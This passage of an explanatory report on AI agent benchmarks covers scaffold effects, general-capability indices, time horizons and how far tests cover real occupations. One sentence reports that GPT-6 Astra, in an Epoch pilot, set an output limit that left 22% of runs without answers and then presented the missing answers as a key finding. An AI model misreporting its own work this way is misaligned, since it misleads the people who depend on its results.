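|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 / 34.9 | 50.9 / 51.6 | 79.4 / 80.3 | 53.2 |
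| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 / 52.4 | 63.3 / 66.7 | 82.8 / 83.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 / 77.3 | 60.4 / 63.3 | 84.3 / 86.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 / 91.0 | 69.4 / 71.9 | 86.9 / 85.4 | 97.9 |

Each pair of numbers in a row comes from the same two agents, which is not true of most sets of domain scores. The results also show that performance in one domain is a poor guide to performance in another. At extra-high effort, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the baseline agent's score by 20 points on the games but lowered it by 3 on the labyrinths.

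The stop-and-report instruction helped on the games and labyrinths but made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench. Rodionov developed it while working on ARC-AGI-3, so the improvement on the labyrinths is better evidence that it helps more widely. The instruction also made the agent use more tokens on the games and the labyrinths, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent benefited from reconsidering its approach or just from doing more work.

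The specialised agent did better at every setting, although it had no extra information about the rules of the games. It organised past observations by level and attempt, required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked, and used a script to decide when to restart a lost game. The general agent could have done the first two itself, and its instructions already explained when to restart. In a separate experiment, Rodionov added only the restart script to the stop-and-report agent, and this change closed between 34% and 60% of the gap.

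The specialised agent's lead over the general agent fell from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was only 9 points short of a perfect score. The specialised agent made up three-quarters of that shortfall, compared with little more than a quarter with GPT-5.5. The smaller lead therefore does not necessarily mean that better models need less help from a scaffold.

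Practice did not reliably help either. In another experiment, the agent solved seven tutorial labyrinths before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort settings, by as much as 8.5 points. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at extra-high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort. An employer can't assume that an agent will improve after working on similar tasks earlier in the same session.

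The agent was unchanged, but Rodionov had to write an interface to each environment, and chose, for example, not to give the agent a command on Terminal-Bench that runs a program and waits for it to finish. Three environments are also too few to support a claim about new ones, especially when one consists of the command-line work that Codex was made for. The study comes close to the fifth level of testing that ICLR Blogposts found empty, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with a company's systems if nobody had written a clear description of them.

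### When the scaffold matters

Estimates of the scaffold's influence vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite differences of nearly 48 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software-repair test. Dan and colleagues found that on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

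Some reported scaffold effects may be due to chance, because an agent's score changes when the same scaffold is run again. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%, and no scaffold was consistently best.

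Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success.

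Models may also do best in scaffolds from their own developers. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this a "home-field advantage" and give the example of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent software. Liu and Han found little sign of it in a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could have been chance.

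These findings are compatible if the scaffold matters less among well-developed coding agents than in other kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, although the second is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. Command-line agents all work with text and commands, while web agents differ in what they see of a page and how they act on it. An airline that wants an agent to use its website therefore has more reason to test the exact combination of model and scaffold than a software company choosing among established coding agents.

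### Specialised and simple agents

If a simple agent did as well as specialised ones, a company could use it across domains and maintain much less software. ICLR Blogposts argues that simple agents already come close, and gives two comparisons.

In the first, SWE-Agent solved 67% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at about $2.50 each, and Mini SWE-Agent solved 65% at $0.37 each. Both used Claude Sonnet 4. SWE-Agent has 4,161 lines of code, while Mini SWE-Agent has 131 and gives the model little more than a command line. The two-point difference is ten tasks, and Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to six points. The two agents therefore performed about equally well, and Mini SWE-Agent was much cheaper. But both were built for software engineering, so the comparison is evidence for simplicity more than for generality.

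The other comparison uses *AstaBench*, a set of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research on which Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 agents. Asta v0, a system with specialised parts for different research tasks, scored highest, with 53.0% at $3.40 per problem. ReAct, a basic loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, came second when run with GPT-5, scoring 44.0% at $0.31 per problem.

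The two agents used different models. Asta v0 used a mixture that included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, but not GPT-5. It also had its own tools, while ReAct had only the standard ones. The nine-point gap therefore combines the effects of scaffold, model and tools. ReAct scored 39.4% with o3, so changing only the model changed its score by about half that gap.

The averages also hide where the specialised system was better:

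| Kind of work | Asta v0 | Cost per problem | ReAct with GPT-5 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding literature | 62.2% | $0.58 | 54.6% | $0.30 |
| Writing and running code | 47.6% | $0.19 | 55.0% | $0.35 |
| Data analysis | 33.2% | $0.25 | 30.5% | $0.09 |
| Whole research projects | 68.8% | $12.57 | 36.1% | $0.49 |
| Average | 53.0% | $3.40 | 44.0% | $0.31 |

Almost all of Asta v0's lead and extra cost comes from whole research projects. Without them, Asta v0 would average 47.7% and the simple agent 46.7%. The simple agent would have been the better choice for a laboratory that wanted help with code. A laboratory that wanted complete projects might have paid for Asta v0, but its 68.8% score on them is an average of partial credit for the steps in each project. No agent completed every step in more than 5% of projects.

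The Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a fairer comparison, because it ran the same models in specialised scaffolds and in a "generalist" scaffold that used the same tools and prompts for every test. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons. These results favour specialisation more than the Mini SWE-Agent comparison does, perhaps because the generalist scaffold was not especially good. Simple agents can also differ in quality. On AstaBench, GPT-5 scored 44.0% in ReAct but 37.5% in Smolagents Coder, another general agent.

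Specialised scaffolds can also perform worse with newer models. When Bragg and colleagues moved their agents to GPT-5, ReAct improved but several specialised agents got worse, including those for answering questions from the literature and for data analysis. They suggest OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to work well in common loops like ReAct, making it work less well with less familiar designs. Whatever the cause, a company with a specialised agent needs to retest it before switching to a newer model, even if that model scores higher on other tests.

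## How well a general score predicts performance in one domain

A company that cannot test an agent on the company's own tasks has to infer its performance from scores on other tests. This is reasonable to the extent that models that do well on one test also do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in people's results on mental tests and attributed it to a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences across many tests. Researchers have since found a general factor in language models' scores. The differences it leaves unexplained are small on average, but they can determine which of two similar models is better at a particular job.

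### A general factor in a small table

The invented scores below belong to four models. Two of the tests require an agent and two are written exams.

| Model | Airline service | Desktop work | Maths | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 15 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| B | 47 | 51 | 29 | 33 | 40 |
| C | 49 | 53 | 67 | 71 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 80 |

Model D scores highest on every test and model A scores lowest, so the average summarises both well. It is a worse guide to B and C, because C's average is 20 points higher than B's but its airline service score is only 2 points higher.

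Principal component analysis can quantify this impression. The analyst first standardizes each test's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The first component is the weighted sum of the four standardized scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In this table the weights are equal, so the first component is proportional to the average of the standardized scores. It accounts for 91% of the variance in the scores.

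The next step is to subtract what the first component predicts and repeat the search on the remainders. Model B averages 40, so its remainders are +7, +11, −11 and −7. The second component has positive weights for the two agent tests and negative weights for the exams. It accounts for 8% of the variance, with B and C at opposite ends.

With real data, some components are only noise. To filter them out, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate tables of random numbers the same size as the real table and keep only the components that are larger than those the random tables usually produce.

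### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each test it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score, which in its usual form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from overlapping results, so a model needs only four test scores to receive an index value. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch also publishes versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. If a model has a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160, its maths results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get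 a low general score despite being very capable in its own domain.

One number can summarise so many tests because their results are strongly correlated. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across 17 tests was 0.73, with medians of 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's page later swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A coding test therefore predicts how models rank on a maths test almost as well as how they rank on another coding test. However, the categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", not lines of work such as customer service.

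Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance, much less than in the invented table, and its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar. The second has positive weights for several agent tests, including OSWorld and The Agent Company, which simulates office work. It has negative weights for vision tests and for the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

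The agentic component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which might make models look more alike than they are.

### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores on different tests would be correlated. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

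The early history of large language models supports the deep explanation. Developers trained them to predict the next word in fairly unfiltered web text, and the models beat specialised systems at many language tasks without separate training for each one. Other AI systems are evidence against it. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if any improvement carried over to everything. But the gains from that training might carry over widely, and a deep ability could exist alongside some specialisation. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent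 explanation but says its evidence is not strong.

Which explanation is right matters little to an airline whose agents will do work that developers have trained models to do, but it matters for unusual work. In the deep world, a high general score would be good evidence that a model can do unusual work, while in the contingent world the model might be bad at it until somebody trained it. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so a collection of surprising tests would be biased towards failures.

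### Do work-like tests measure something separate?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether tests that resemble paid work add anything to a general score. The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs every model in the same set-up. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard had 548 configurations, each consisting of one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 tests. Four tests were "economic": GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench, τ²-Bench and τ-Banking. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 tests.

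Zhu used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, separates the variance a test shares with other tests from the variance unique to it. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, meaning the variance the three factors explained together. That share depends on the number of factors and would be 100% by definition with only one. None of Zhu's criteria for choosing the number of factors selected three. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of all the variance in the scores, which is a more direct measure of dominance.

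Much of this general factor reflects progress over time. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in models' values on the factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the trend over time from every test, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. This was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set for this hypothesis before the analysis, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed. The size of the drop was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points.

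Zhu tested whether the economic tests form a factor of their own after this adjustment. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic tests loaded together on one of them. A test of broad factual knowledge also loaded on that factor, more strongly than τ²-Bench or τ-Banking did, so it is hard to interpret the factor as an ability to do paid work.

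For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. One prediction used the plain average of the 11 scores. The other used three factors, which Zhu estimated again for each round from the training models alone, so that nothing about the held-out models could leak in. The measure of interest was

ΔMSE = MSE(average) − MSE(three factors),

where MSE is the mean squared error on scores scaled to a variance of 1. A positive value means that the three factors predicted better. The pooled result was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Put differently, the average already explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was largest for τ-Banking, at 0.056, and for τ²-Bench the interval included zero.

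These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. Another linear method gave almost the same improvement, but the change was negative with two methods based on decision trees (−0.23 for random forests and −0.18 for gradient boosting). The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods predicted less accurately even from the average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. Still, the finding would be stronger if Zhu's plan had specified a method.

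The three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic tests, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. Zhu also left the other three economic tests among the predictors. As a result, a buyer who has only exam scores might make less accurate predictions than these figures suggest.

### Why the structural and predictive tests can disagree

Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it explains more variance than random data would produce. With 96 configurations and 12 tests, the second factor had to explain as much variance as 1.57 tests, but the second component in Zhu's unadjusted data explained only 0.91. The predictive test is easier to pass because prediction errors only have to shrink consistently enough for the interval for the reduction to exclude zero.

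The invented table has the same feature. Its second component accounts for variance equal to about a third of a single test's, far less than random numbers would usually produce in a table of that size, so parallel analysis would reject it. But a buyer who used only the average would expect airline scores of 40 for B and 60 for C. Including the second component changes those predictions to 49 and 51, much closer to the actual scores of 47 and 49.

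Zhu recommends that anyone proposing a new test run both checks. If the test has no factor of its own and several factors predict it no better than the average does, it is probably another measure of general progress.

### How often two tests rank models the same way

A correlation is hard to apply to a purchase, but it can be converted into the chance that two tests agree about which of two models is better. Suppose that scores on a general test and a domain test both follow a normal distribution, with correlation r. For two models picked at random, the difference between them on one test then also has correlation r with the difference on the other. The tests agree if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of this is

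P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If r is 0.7, the arcsine is 0.775 radians and the probability that the two tests agree is about 75%. Unrelated tests would agree 50% of the time. Epoch's median rank correlation for tests in different categories is 0.68, which for normal data corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70, so this example is realistic. The same conversion gives about 80% for two tests in one category.

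The 75% is an average over all pairs, including those in which one model is far stronger. The table shows how the chance depends on the gap between the two models' general scores, again with a correlation of 0.7. For a gap of g standard deviations, the chance is Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap on the general test, in standard deviations | Chance that the domain test agrees |
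|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |

If two models score almost the same on the general test, their order on that test predicts their order in the domain little better than chance. The correlation between general and domain scores also falls when the models are similar. In a group whose general scores have half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.7 becomes about 0.44, and the chance that both tests rank a random pair in the same order drops to about 65%.

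Published correlations tend to come from groups of models that vary much more than those on a buyer's shortlist. Epoch AI points out that one of its data sources runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and that almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Buyers usually choose among current models, where the general score is least informative.

### Close rivals change places

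The leading models of autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports general scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in maths, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company choosing by the general index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. Astra's general lead was also within the range of Epoch's revisions, since *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can change a model's score.

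By November, two broad scores ranked different models first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, but Astra leads on building interactive 3D scenes, robotics and agentic scientific research. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering. Their test has 206 tasks from 11 domains, which they chose because they expect the strongest models to be most valuable there. Choosing other domains could easily have put a different model first.

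Epoch has also compared models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the output against Epoch's standards for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Some of the failures would have been serious if they had gone unnoticed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

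In November, Hong (2026) again reported on six models that had tried Epoch's own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, so even the highest general scores available did not guarantee work of the quality Epoch expects.

Tests of this kind have few tasks and come from one employer, so another organisation might get different results. Their scores also don't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

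### The same model at different levels

A buyer could not infer how often an agent will succeed from even a perfect correlation. Two tests could rank every model identically while the best model scored 90% on one and 10% on the other.

The research group METR compares levels across domains using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates this for nine existing tests. The model behind the estimates, leaving aside an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, is

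P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average for β in software was about 0.6.

In July 2025 the leading models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on tests of software, maths and scientific questions. Their horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use would succeed about 80% of the time on a software task that takes a person 20 minutes, and about 12% of the time on a desktop task of the same length.

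Differences this large between domains can exceed those between generations of models. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rough conversion, a 40- to 100-fold difference between domains equals 27 to 33 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The computer-use estimates were the least certain. METR had only overall scores for some tests, including OSWorld, and had to assume that success falls with task length at the same rate as in software. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so this specific weakness may account for much of the gap with software. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons but were roughly two years behind. Agents have since passed the human baseline on OSWorld, and the 2025 ratio is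 out of date.

No current ratio replaces the earlier one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, but the largest gap it has measured between these groups of tests is about two orders of magnitude.

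### Predicting from how a model works

A correlation between two tests is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of test better predicts the other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides some evidence on this from transcripts, the full records of how models solved tasks. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts from easy tasks that models had solved correctly and judge which came from the more capable model. They calibrated these judgments on older models of known capability, then predicted how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks.

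The researchers also tried to predict capability in one domain from transcripts in another. The table gives the mean squared errors, so lower is better. The last column shows the error from assuming that every new model is as capable as the average older one.

| Capability predicted | Own domain's transcripts | Coding or cybersecurity transcripts | Maths or science transcripts | Average of older models |
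|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.59–2.52 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.94–1.16 | 1.39 |
| Maths | 0.42 | 0.08–0.31 | – | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.08–0.31 | – | 0.65 |

Transcripts of models working as agents on coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted performance in maths and science about as well as transcripts from those domains did. Maths and science transcripts, however, did not predict coding or cybersecurity performance significantly better than the simple average did. A buyer who can examine records from only one kind of test would therefore do better to choose an agentic test, at least for technical work.

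The reason is less clear. The agentic transcripts include tool calls and their results, which may reveal more about a model than a worked answer does, but the subject matter may also be responsible. The researchers say that separating these explanations would require agentic and non-agentic tasks within the same domain. None of the four domains resembles customer service, so the result does not establish that coding transcripts would help an airline.

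The method can also fail when models change. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. In one physics example, the judge preferred a longer answer for its rigorous derivation and missed an error in it.

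## How much real work the tests cover

Researchers can compare an agent's scores across domains only where tests exist. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 agent tests, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government catalogue of occupations to see which kinds of work the tests cover. They found a great many programming tasks and very few from law or management.

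### Matching test tasks to occupations

The catalogue, O\*NET, describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. Wang and colleagues arranged it into two trees. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, then occupations, then tasks. For example, the family "business and financial operations" includes accountants, whose tasks include preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill tree divides work into 41 kinds of activity, such as getting information or working with computers, regardless of occupation. Both trees include physical work, so tests of office software alone cannot fully cover either.

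A test qualified if the agent acted in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks resembled work. The 43 tests include SWE-bench, OSWorld, GAIA, GDPval and two tests of physical work. GPT-5 read the instructions for each task and listed every branch of the two trees that the task belonged to. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system might belong under computing, media or both.

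GPT-5 read 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. For large tests, the researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added few new categories. This saved money, but it may have missed rare kinds of work in the largest tests. For example, GPT-5 read 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks. The researchers checked the procedure by reordering the tasks they had already drawn, which cannot show what the remaining tasks would have added.

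People also checked the mapping, but the paper gives two different accounts of the check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each test, and agreement was 92% for domains and 93% for skills. Either way, up to about one assignment in ten is doubtful. The students disagreed with the model mostly on GAIA and ColBench, a software test, because their tasks include little information about any workplace.

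The researchers then calculated

coverage = categories matched by at least one task / all categories in the tree.

The 43 tests together cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Skill coverage is higher partly because a single task can involve several skills while belonging to one narrow occupation. Many skill categories also include both digital and physical work, so an agent looking something up in a database counts towards the same skill as a mechanic inspecting an engine.

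### What a coverage figure hides

The two percentages equal 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. Wang and colleagues define coverage by paths through the tree, which could be read as including individual occupations. But every domain percentage they report is a multiple of 1/23, so they evidently counted job families. The 56.5% therefore does not mean that tests cover more than half of all occupations, let alone half of all work.

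The table converts some of the researchers' percentages into counts. The Remote Labor Index is a set of freelance projects, and the researchers had nine of them. WebShop is a test of online shopping.

| Test | Tasks in the test | Tasks GPT-5 read | Job families, of 23 | Skills, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| GAIA | 466 | 300 | 11 | 11 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
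| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 300 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 tests | 72,342 | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

A job family counts as covered if even one task matches it, so nine freelance projects can cover five families. GAIA covers as many families as GDPval, although GAIA's questions aren't tied to any occupation. GPT-5 assigned 77% of tasks to more than one domain, so a general research question on a medical topic might have counted towards healthcare. The table implies that the other 42 tests add only two job families to the 11 that GDPval covers.

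Coverage also doesn't reflect how many tasks each category has. Suppose 60% of workers are in care, 30% in sales and 10% in computing, and a test has one care task, one sales task and 98 computing tasks. Its coverage is 100%. A stricter measure would take the smaller of each category's share of workers and share of tasks, then add these up, giving 1% + 1% + 10% = 12%.

Wang and colleagues don't calculate such a measure, but they do compare the number of tasks in each job family with employment and pay. Tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a family with 7.6% of US employment. Three other families involve mostly digital work and have few tasks:

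| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 examples. This is more than the number of tasks GPT-5 read, so each task was probably counted once for every family it matched. If so, law has fewer than 70 matches across all 43 tests. Mapping errors could easily double or halve such a small number, but they could not bring it close to the number for computing.

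The digital shares call for more caution because a language model had to label each O\*NET task as either digital or physical. It may have labelled supervising staff and negotiating with suppliers as digital because they are hardly physical, even though an agent could not do them with files and software alone. The 88% for management may therefore overstate how much of a manager's job could become an agent test.

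The tests cover skills just as unevenly. To estimate how much each skill matters in the labour market, the researchers multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the skill's importance in that occupation and added up the results. Getting information accounts for 3.1% of the total and working with computers for 2.4%, but these two skills dominate the tests. Interacting with other people is part of most jobs but makes up very little of the tests.

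A task can also belong to an occupation without resembling the work people do in it. Of the tasks, 27% require only one skill. Looking up a contract's end date is relevant to legal work, but it is much simpler than advising a client whether to end the contract.

### Three attempts at broader tests

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done, and matched them to O\*NET to cover most of the occupation's activities.

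Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design. The product takes a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation grade a model by comparing its product with the professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the comparisons were not perfectly blind.

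In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on the 220 tasks that experts graded, at 47.6%. That figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. It also doesn't measure how much of the work was ready to use, since an expert comparing two reports may prefer the better of two flawed ones or reject a usable one because the other looks more polished. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

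Each GDPval task supplies its context in the request, and the model responds once. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. A lawyer's task might therefore involve drafting a memo from supplied documents, but not learning from the client that an important document is missing. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context, so GDPval scores probably overstate performance in jobs where much of the work is figuring out what is needed.

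*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on work that clients have paid for. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and drawing up plans for a bathroom. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5. The researchers used Upwork's categories because O\*NET describes long-term occupations and fitted freelance work less well.

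Evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the best agent reached 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. News reports quoted 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this earlier figure came from 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the run. Counting the missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%.

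Part of the rise came from a better setup rather than better models. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent also had a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The newer rates may be closer to what a well-equipped company could achieve.

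The third test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of California, Berkeley. It groups O\*NET occupations by the software-based work they involve and excludes those that are not mainly digital, which leaves 55 fields. Professionals submitted projects they had already completed, and engineers turned them into 1,490 tasks with automatic graders. One task is to place a running cheetah from one video into a race in another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

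Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard run by one of the test's funders, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026. It completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks and scored 77.4% with partial credit. The best agent in Sun and colleagues' original results, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24.0% of a different set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the archived leaderboard for the first version, offers a closer comparison with those results and lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored five and eight points higher on version 1.1 than on the first version, so the new tasks are probably somewhat easier for agents.

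| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Highest-earning digital occupations in large US sectors | Completed freelance projects | Professionals' past projects in 55 digital fields |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects | 1,490 tasks, of which 122 are in the current public set |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | A client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | Automatic checks award full marks |
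| Best result | 47.6% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

### How broad the broad tests are

Sun and colleagues used a language model to help match earlier tests to their 55 fields. GDPval covers 16 of them, the Remote Labor Index 14 and SWE-bench five. Thirteen fields have no tasks in any of 16 major tests. GDPval therefore covers 29% of these fields, but it covers 48% of the 23 job families used by Wang and colleagues. Finer categories are harder to cover fully, so a coverage percentage means little without the list of categories. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields because its designers drew up the list and then collected tasks to match.

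A test set can cover every field and still provide very little evidence about some of them. The current public set has 19 tasks in computing and mathematics, 19 in business and finance, and two in law. One of the legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register under a set of rules. An agent that passes it has done work a law firm needs, but has not shown that it can draft a contract or judge the strength of a case.

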